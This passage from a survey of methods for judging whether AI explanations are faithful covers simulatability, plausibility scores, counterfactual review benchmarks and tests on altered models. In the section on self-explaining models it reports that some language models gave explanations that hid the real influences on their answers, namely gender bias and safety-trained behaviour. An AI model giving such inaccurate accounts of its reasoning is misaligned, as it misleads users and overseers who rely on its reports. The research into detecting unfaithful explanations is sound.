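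The overall gain is less impressive than it looks, because a trivial rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores between 0.76 and 0.89, while the trained models score between 0.85 and 0.90. But users can already see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion, and what they can't see is whether the model would have given the same answer without it. On answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule is no better than chance, while training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82.

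The remaining false credits mostly concern default outputs. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of them, and in 48 the model would have given the same answer without the credited information. When the model knows a fact from memory, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, the correct last line is "none" even if the prompt states that fact.

Reruns classify these cases reliably only if the model's default is clear. Suppose a model gives an answer 40% of the time without a suggestion and 90% of the time with it. When the model gives the suggested answer, four reruns will label the suggestion influential about 48% of the time, non-influential about 18% of the time, and otherwise leave the case unscored. The scored cases are therefore mainly those where the answer was very unlikely or very likely without the suggestion.

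The skill also transfers unevenly. Qwen3-8B improved on two kinds of information it had not seen in training, but barely improved on notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Training it on user suggestions alone lowered its score for crediting tool output from 0.72 to 0.53.

### Predicting the model with and without its explanation

Another way to grade an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. Researchers call this simulatability, and the predictor is now usually another language model. Prediction accuracy alone is a poor measure because it again gives explanations credit for the model's default outputs. If a model approves 95% of loan applications, a predictor that always guesses "approved" will be right 95% of the time, whatever the explanation, or with none.

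*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures how much an explanation improves a predictor's accuracy. It also corrects for explanations that give away the answer, as in "the answer is B because…". It computes the gain separately for explanations that reveal the answer on their own and those that don't, then averages the two, so an explanation method cannot get a high score just by revealing the answer more often.

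Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go one step further and divide by the room for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 0.80 to 0.86 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.965 both give a score of 0.30, so small measurement errors change the score a lot when the behaviour is already predictable. Normalised comprehensiveness has the same weakness, which Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

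They asked 18 models questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what the original model would answer for a real patient who differed in at most two recorded features. Seeing the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% after normalisation. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better, but the closed models showed no clear trend.

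A predictor cannot reach 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even always predicting the most likely answer would score only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores are similar, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but they are 46% and 38% of those maximums.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain anything particular to the model by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain, averaged by family, was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The difference is consistent across families, and the researchers attribute it to self-knowledge. But a substitute contains no inside information about the model, so most of the gain must come from something else, such as a sensible account of how the features relate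 to the answer. The full gain therefore tends to overstate faithfulness.

Explanations can also mislead. In a version of the trolley problem, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Across models, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

A baseline without the explanation also helps to interpret training results. Hase and Potts reward a model for reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers to related questions. They select questions on which the simulator and the model disagree, so that the model's behaviour is not obvious in advance. Training improved prediction on four datasets, but on two of them prediction improved just as clearly when the simulator saw only the model's original answer. The model had become more consistent, and therefore easier to predict,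 without explaining itself better.

The gain from explanations also depends on the judge predicting the model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.31 but a stronger judge's by only 0.15, because the stronger judge already predicted more answers correctly without them.

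A predictor may even ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a task and its class names. On several datasets, their predictions still matched more than 70% of another model's outputs, although that model was wrong on half of the test items. Adding explanations changed little. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Ph.D." and "Professor", yet both had an average score of 0.712.

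Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" forces the simulator to use the explanations, but the best-scoring explanation in that setting just named the class behind each label, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing on more of the model's errors, and using several simulators.

Other recent work at least compares prediction with and without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one simulator with explanations and another without. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns attribution scores into written explanations and measures how much these improve prediction. Naming only the most influential sentence of a passage helped more than also listing important words, and rewriting the explanation more fluently did not necessarily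 help.

People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. When Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, seeing explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

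## When people judge the explanation: what plausibility scores reward

The explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment made people more confident but hardly more accurate. If the researchers had asked only how convincing the explanations were, they would probably have judged them a success.

Researchers measure plausibility either by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one that people made for the same input, such as highlighted words in a text or the outline of a tumour on a scan. In the second case, the score is the overlap between the two, for instance the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explainable AI (XAI) methods. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

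Neither measure uses the model's probability for its output. The tumour's outline is the same whether the model gives its diagnosis a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, and whether or not the diagnosis is right. The ceiling effect and credit for default outputs therefore can't affect plausibility scores directly. The scores could still favour probable outputs indirectly, either because people prefer explanations of outputs they expected or because models rely on more human-like features in easy cases. The second possibility has slight support, since the same twelve attribution methods overlapped more with doctors' outlines on a brain-scan task (89% model accuracy) than on a knee-scan task (70%), but the tasks also differ in other ways.

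### Wrong advice with a good explanation

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested how convincing explanations affect medical decisions. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether that finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

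Twenty of the X-rays came with no explanation, twenty with a Grad-CAM heat map, twenty with a short text and twenty with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports. Three radiologists rated each explanation's factual correctness, which is different from both faithfulness and plausibility. They rated it separately from whether the suggestion was right. A text can describe a shadow on the lung accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

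Over all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because two effects cancelled out. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the suggestion was right but its explanation was comparatively poor, they were 6.6 and 5.7 points more accurate with text alone. Both effects arose because text made people agree with the suggestion more often, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% for the other types. The most harmful combination was a wrong suggestion with a comparatively accurate text, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree than with no explanation.

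Participants nevertheless liked the text best. They gave it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, while heat maps came last at 3.11, below having no explanation. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. A developer who relied on these preferences would have chosen text, which did worst when the system's suggestions were wrong.

Text and heat maps worked best together. When good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor ones accompanied incorrect suggestions, participants who saw both text and heat maps were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text. This benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the study's other effects did not.

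### Why conviction needs a link to correctness

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* explains such results by what it calls the validity assumption. In ordinary conversation, people take a convincing explanation as a sign that the conclusion is true, and they think it dishonest to argue persuasively for a falsehood. An attribution method produces a heat map for any prediction, and it isn't designed to make the map less convincing when the prediction is wrong.

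The paper proves that a person and an AI system cannot together beat the better of the two if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a doctor deciding alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. The doctor either accepts the AI's answer or decides alone.

| Accepts the AI when it is right | Accepts the AI when it is wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
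|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% | 79.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 85% |

More persuasive explanations move the doctor from the first row to the second. Accuracy improves, but only towards the 80% that the AI would have achieved alone. The doctor and the AI together exceed 80% in the third row, where the explanations persuade the doctor less often overall but mostly when the AI is right.

Selecting methods for plausibility can also increase the number of misleading explanations. The paper tested this with 16 attribution methods on brain scans. It counted an explanation as misleading if its overlap with the tumour exceeded the model's probability for the correct diagnosis by more than a set margin. With two possible diagnoses, these are mainly convincing explanations of confident errors. Methods with higher average overlap produced more misleading explanations. This follows partly from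 the definition, since raising every overlap score puts more explanations past the margin. The result is still a fair warning, because a method that becomes more convincing will also do so where the model is wrong, unless someone designs it not to.

The paper proposes rewarding plausibility only to the extent that it tracks the quality of the model's decisions. One such score, from earlier work by the same researchers, is the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the model's probability for the correct diagnosis. This correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods. The score is designed to reward high probability, but for the correct answer rather than for whatever the model predicted.

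The remedy can conflict with faithfulness. A model may base its prediction on the right part of a scan and still get the tumour's grade wrong. A faithful heat map would highlight the tumour and look convincing, and this score would penalise it.

### Explanations that nobody can use

An explanation that nobody can follow has failed too. A complete list of a network's parameters would be faithful, but no doctor could learn anything from it. The 2023 paper allows for this in its case against plausibility by separating what people understand from what they find convincing. In its example, a classifier recognises a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heat map over the flower may puzzle people, but adding text that names the flower makes the model's reasoning clear. People can then understand the explanation and still reject the reasoning, as a good explanation of a bad decision should allow.

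Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked whether faithfulness metrics identify the explanations people can use. Their 1,150 participants studied an image classifier's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its outputs for new images. The test included no heat maps, so the maps could not give away the answers. The table shows accuracy relative to people who trained without maps, whose score is 1.

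| Task | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Map unrelated to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Two species of fox | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, and Grad-CAM revealed this best. None of the six methods helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues also scored each method by deleting the pixels it ranked highest. These faithfulness scores did not predict which methods helped people, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative.

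That correlation is based on few data points, since each task had only six methods. But the methods explained the same classifier within each task, so differences in ceiling between models cannot have caused the mismatch. Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A map that highlights a fox's ears shows where the classifier's evidence was, but not what about the ears mattered.

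### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible and still mislead. They examine text classifiers built in two parts. A selector picks some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the predictor receives nothing else.

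In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would change the prediction, but a reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will naturally conclude that this word determined the prediction.

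The selector can also encode its decision in the pattern of the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words in news articles. It predicted the original model's choice among four topics 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. Nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this result doesn't prove they did. A selector could also signal a default class by leaving out the evidence for all the others.

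Their criterion, aligned faithfulness, requires that an explanation accurately describe what the model did and that the model have worked the way people infer from the explanation. They reject plausibility as a goal because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it.

They propose reversing the order of the steps, so that the model first classifies the full text. A selector then chooses words to support that decision, and a final step checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. People can then correctly read the highlight as evidence for a decision already made, although it may not include all the evidence.

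The final check is a sufficiency test that records only the class, so almost any highlight for a default output will pass. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass, and they add a contrast to find more informative ones. In one example, a model classifies a story about Ohio suing the retailer Best Buy as science and technology instead of business. One highlight contains words that would have led the model to answer "business", and another contains words that change the answer back to "science and technology". A highlight that has to change the answer cannot pass just because the answer was the default.

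### Probable to the model, expected by the reader

A model's most probable output may not be the one its user expected. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, give an example from nursery admissions. Children who already have good childcare have a 54% chance of going on the waiting list and an 11% chance of getting priority, so a parent might expect the waiting list. But for one such child, with average health and parents in demanding jobs, the model predicts priority with a probability close to 100%.

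Some evidence suggests that people rate explanations more highly when they expected the output. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, participants rated explanations as more useful when they agreed with the AI, even after adjustment for the explanations' factual correctness, and the gap was larger for text than for heat maps. The 2023 paper on plausibility reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with an AI's help. On a scale from 0 to 10, the surgeons rated how closely each heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not.

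Both results leave the direction of causation open. The paper concludes that convincing maps lead doctors to agree, and adjusting for how easy each scan was supports this. But the surgeons had recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so those who already disagreed may have rated the map lower for that reason. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this kind of judgement "explanation confirmation bias". Its researchers noticed it in themselves when they thought well of heat maps that highlighted the words they would have chosen.

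In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people agreed with an AI about 91% of the time when it fitted their intuitions about the task and only 22% to 25% of the time when it did not. But people can agree with an output while ignoring the reasons for it, so their agreement doesn't show how they would rate the explanation. Some people interviewed for *EUCA* (2021) said they would hardly bother to check an explanation if the prediction was what they expected.

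Explanations may also add little when people expected the output. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants expected the AI to be mostly right and found explanations more helpful when it was wrong. Most participants in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* wanted no explanation when a text classifier did what they expected. Maruf and colleagues found that people who had expected a different outcome especially valued explanations that addressed the conflict with their expectations.

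Explanations that address people's surprise at an output do not always seem appropriate to them. In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), 181 people saw explanations of a text classifier's outputs. Explanations of why the classifier chose a class seemed appropriate when people had expected that class. When they had expected a different class, neither these explanations nor explanations of why the classifier had *not* chosen the expected class seemed appropriate.

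The evidence is thin. None of these experiments varies the probability the model assigns to its output while keeping the explanation and the reader's expectations the same. They also measure different things, including usefulness, agreement and whether people want an explanation at all. They give some reason to think that people favour explanations of outputs they agree with, but they do not show that people favour explanations of high-probability outputs.

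Which explanation method looks best can still depend on how well the model matches people's expectations. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked people to predict the answers of two question-answering models. One usually answered correctly. The other had learned to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". It followed this rule reliably, so its behaviour was regular even though its answers seemed strange to people.

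| What participants saw | Predicted the accurate model's answer | Predicted the strange model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

When participants predicted the strange model's answers without explanations, they gave the correct answer to the question three times as often as the model's answer, although they saw the model's answer after every question. Explanations helped with both models, but integrated gradients worked better for the accurate model and plain gradients for the strange one. The highlighting may have given away some of the answers, since participants could see it while making their predictions.

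In a second experiment, people compared highlights from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When the choice was between the accurate model and the strange one, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the choice was between the accurate model and a moderately good one, they chose correctly 52% of the time with integrated gradients and 85% with plain gradients. In half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison, people complained about irrelevant words. González and colleagues leave open whether the integrated gradients highlights were more faithful than the plain gradients ones.

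## Checking metrics where the right answer is known: edited restaurant reviews and altered models

It is hard to tell which of two explanations is more faithful without knowing what the model relied on. Some researchers therefore design tests where the answer is known. They change one thing in the input, or one fact inside the model, and check explanations or faithfulness metrics against what happens.

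### Reviews that differ in one respect

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review so that only one aspect of the meal changed, either food, service, ambiance or noise. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

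Changing the food and leaving the rest alone comes close to what Woodward calls an intervention. Its effect on a classifier that predicts the overall rating is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

where N is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible ratings. An explanation method has to predict this list of changes without seeing the edited review. Its error is

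error = average over all pairs of Dist(measured effect, predicted effect)

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the predicted and actual effects, "normdiff" compares only their sizes, and L2, the straight-line distance, depends on both. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.30 in a two-class model. An explanation that predicts a fall of 0.45 has the right direction and an L2 error of 0.28. One that predicts a rise of 0.65 has a perfect normdiff of 0 even though its direction is the opposite of the actual effect, and its L2 error is 1.84.

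The right answer here is the edit's effect on the classifier's predictions, which can differ from its effect on human ratings. Changing a review's description of the service from negative to positive raised human ratings by 0.98 stars on average but raised a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.42. A faithful explanation of the classifier has to report the 1.42, even if 0.98 seems more reasonable.

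The table gives errors for BERT with five rating classes. Lower is better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | L2 | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching review | Uses a different real review with the desired aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Deletes the concept from the classifier's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
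| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each label | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model that cannot represent the concept | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along an internal direction for the concept | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random | Subtracts one random list of probabilities from another | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

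The first row was meant as a simple baseline, yet only S-Learner and INLP matched or beat it on any distance. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did no better than random at predicting the direction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because, unlike the matching review and S-Learner, they don't use the target of the edit. They give one answer for "food", which can't be right both when the food gets better and when it gets worse.

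A method can also get a low L2 error by predicting almost no effect. With three rating classes and an LSTM, CausaLM had the lowest L2 error of any method, 0.53, and a normdiff of 0.52, although its cosine distance was 1.00, the same as random. If a method always predicts no effect, its L2 error and normdiff both equal the average size of the true effects. CausaLM's two values were nearly equal, so its predictions were probably close to zero. As with the empty rationale for "no attack", an explanation that names no effect scores well when a classifier's probabilities hardly change.

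The edits are good but not perfect. The majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal in 99% of cases. But one pair contrasts "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" with "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", where the worker who wrote the second version had to remove any opinion of the ambiance. The rating rose from one star to five, and the benchmark attributes that whole change to ambiance.

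Later methods have used the same reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both human edits and matching reviews, and *MCCE* (2024) tests what happens when a method has no information about one or two of the four aspects. *MCCE* describes the collection as the only one its authors know of with human-verified counterfactual texts.

### Do models name the concepts that moved them?

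The same approach works for models that explain themselves. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and in 70% when they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

To measure this more generally, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then compared two numbers for each concept:

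- **Causal effect:** the KL divergence between the model's answers after the change and before it, averaged over the possible changes.
- **Mention rate:** how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these numbers across its concepts. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. Because a single question has few concepts, they used a statistical model to pool information across questions.

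One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| | GPT-3.5: effect, mentions | GPT-4o: effect, mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
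| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

All three models nearly always chose "undetermined". The GPT models explained that the evidence was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help, even though the evidence was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered behaviour learned in safety training, and the explanations left this out.

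Claude kept answering "undetermined" whatever changed, so its three effects are equal to two decimal places. Its score of 0.45 therefore depends on tiny differences, which the method magnifies by rescaling the effects within each question, and on information from other questions. The uncertainty interval is therefore wide, from −0.18 to 1.00. When a model gives the same answer whatever changes, there is little causal effect for an explanation to match, so correlation is a poor way to grade the explanation.

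Over 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with intervals that overlap widely. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. In one medical question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

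GPT-3.5 had a better score than GPT-4o, but its explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training. Matton and colleagues consider hiding social bias potentially worse.

### One intervention, several effect sizes

An intervention shows whether a factor makes a difference, but measuring that difference requires a scale, and these studies use different ones. Abraham and colleagues subtract probabilities (they call them logits in one passage) and also report effects as changes in the predicted star rating. Matton and colleagues use KL divergence.

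*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses log-probability to trace how the steps of a model's written reasoning affect one another. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one earlier step at a time and records the change in each later step's average log-probability per token. A linear model then turns these changes into scores.

The next table applies these scales to the earlier two-class example, in which removing a feature always lowers the logit by 2.

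| Probability, before and after | Predicted class changes? | Size of the change in probabilities (L2) | KL divergence | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 → 0.881 | No | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.731 → 0.269 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.119 → 0.018 | No | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.89 |

So measured causal effects depend on the output scale. The first three measures give the most weight to outputs the model was unsure about, while log-probability gives the most weight to the improbable output. KL divergence also differs between the top and bottom rows, although their probabilities fall by the same amount.

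In a two-class model, probability, log-probability, logit and KL divergence rank interventions in the same order if every intervention lowers the probability of the same output on the same input. The choice of scale matters more in averages over inputs, such as the error for restaurant reviews, where large changes in probability can dominate as they do in plain AOPC. It also affects any correlation that uses the sizes of the effects and not just their order, including Matton and colleagues' score.

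On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT outperformed an earlier method based on KL divergence by up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model. The earlier method also differs by masking steps instead of removing them, so the result does not show which scale is better.

### Metrics tested on altered models

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, put faithfulness metrics to a similar test. By altering a model, they can know which explanation of its answer is faithful. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they alter one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first copy but not for the second.

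For the first copy, a good metric should score the "researcher" explanation higher than the "lawyer" one. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly its diagnosticity. Guessing would give 50%. Both explanations accompany the same answer from the same model, so the answer's starting probability cannot favour either one.

In the main experiments, they altered the models by adding the false fact to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves so that each stated the relevant fact. They tested seven metrics. Four alter the model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes. They cut the reasoning short (early answering), replace it with dots (filler tokens), insert mistakes, or paraphrase it. A change counts as a sign of faithfulness except after paraphrasing, when the answer should stay the same. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed,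 uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation. The other two are simulatability and the counterfactual test, which inserts random words.

The table shows how often each metric preferred the faithful explanation, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Checking facts: Qwen, Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen, Gemma | Reasoning in several steps: Qwen, Gemma |
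|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 75.2, 41.6 | 46.8, 28.6 | 49.0, 46.5 |
| Filler tokens | 82.4, 28.0 | 43.2, 26.6 | 51.5, 47.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 49.3, 40.5 | 57.9, 41.7 | 44.0, 55.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1, 56.3 | 60.9, 58.1 | 51.0, 53.5 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 55.9, 59.8 | 53.9, 50.6 | 49.0, 54.0 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55.4, 54.0 | 55.1, 46.6 | 47.5, 56.0 |
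| Simulatability | 1.3, 7.7 | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.5, 2.0 |
| Counterfactual test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in five of eight tests, which include a fourth task on analogies, but it never scored above 61%. No metric significantly beat guessing on multi-step reasoning.

The filler-tokens metric had the best result in the table with Qwen, but on the same task with Gemma it scored the faithful explanation higher only 28% of the time, possibly because the false fact was already in the prompt. A faithful explanation repeats that fact, so replacing the explanation with dots may have little effect on the output. Removing an unfaithful explanation, which contradicts the prompt, could change the output more. Zaman and Srivastava also raise the out-of-distribution objection, since reasoning cut off in mid-sentence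 is unusual text.

The counterfactual test gives only a pass or a fail, and a tie counts against the metric, so the zeros in the last row do not mean that the test preferred the wrong explanation every time. Confident models will often produce ties on pass-or-fail tests. For the four tests that damage the reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava compared a pass-or-fail version with one that measures the change in the model's prediction score. With Qwen on fact checking, the pass-or-fail version of the filler tokens test scored 0.8% and the continuous version scored 82.4%.

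The procedure depends on the alterations having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on fact checking, but did so less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the false facts contradicted well-known ones, such as the capitals of countries. The right answer was therefore not really known for the analogies, which makes CC-SHAP's 93.9% on them with Gemma, the highest figure in the study, hard to interpret.

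On fact checking, the probability of the explanation's own text separated faithful from unfaithful explanations better than any of the seven metrics did. It worked here because the researchers planted a fact that made one explanation more probable. It would still make a bad metric, because in ordinary use a model can assign a high probability to a false account of its reasoning, especially one that people often give.

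### Labels that nothing in the text predicts

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used a task with no right answer. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with labels assigned at random. Neither the tokens nor their positions predicted the label, and the models classified new sequences no better than chance. An attribution method without biases of its own should therefore pick each position as the most important about equally often.

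On strings of full stops and commas with ModernBERT, the positions picked by plain gradients were 0.66 away from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, while LIME's were 0.07 away. Kamp and colleagues then checked whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency would detect the bias, using sequences of distinct punctuation marks. With BERT, gradients were the most biased method on these sequences in both position and choice of token. Yet all six methods scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both metrics, and gradients scored 0.00.

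Sufficiency was a seemingly perfect zero only because the model's probabilities barely depended on the input, as with DeYoung and colleagues' random words on BoolQ. Comprehensiveness was also near zero, which correctly indicates that there was little to explain. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two scores to check whether a model has learned anything, and they expect the metrics to be more reliable for models that have.

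Random labels provide weaker evidence than an altered model. With random labels, no token should matter, but a network trained on them may still respond slightly more to its first token than to the others, and gradients could be measuring that small sensitivity correctly. However, the methods disagree on the same network, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the methods.

### Why a complete attribution can miss the effect of a small change

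These experiments cover particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

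The theorem concerns how a model's output responds to a small change in one feature. If the model could be any reasonably flexible function, no rule based only on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to distinguish any two possible responses better than guessing, for instance whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Such a rule's worst-case chance of recognising one response plus its worst-case chance of recognising the other is at most 1, and a rule that ignores the model can reach that total.

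A model with one feature shows why. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the model's output is linear between the points in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | At 0.8 | At 1 (input) | At 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Near the input, A's output rises, B's falls and C's stays flat, but all three get a score of 0.4. D behaves exactly like A near the input but gets zero. The proof shows more generally that, whatever a model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the feature any score. If there are other features, the proof uses a model that ignores them, so they get zero and the first feature receives the whole total.

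A feature can thus have a large positive score for a very probable output even if raising that feature slightly would make the output less probable. Using logits instead of probabilities does not help, because the theorem applies to any numerical output.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores predicted which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

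The theorem leaves several options open:

- If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly.
- If the change is small enough, the plain gradient gives the right answer.
- For larger changes, one can make the changes and rerun the model.

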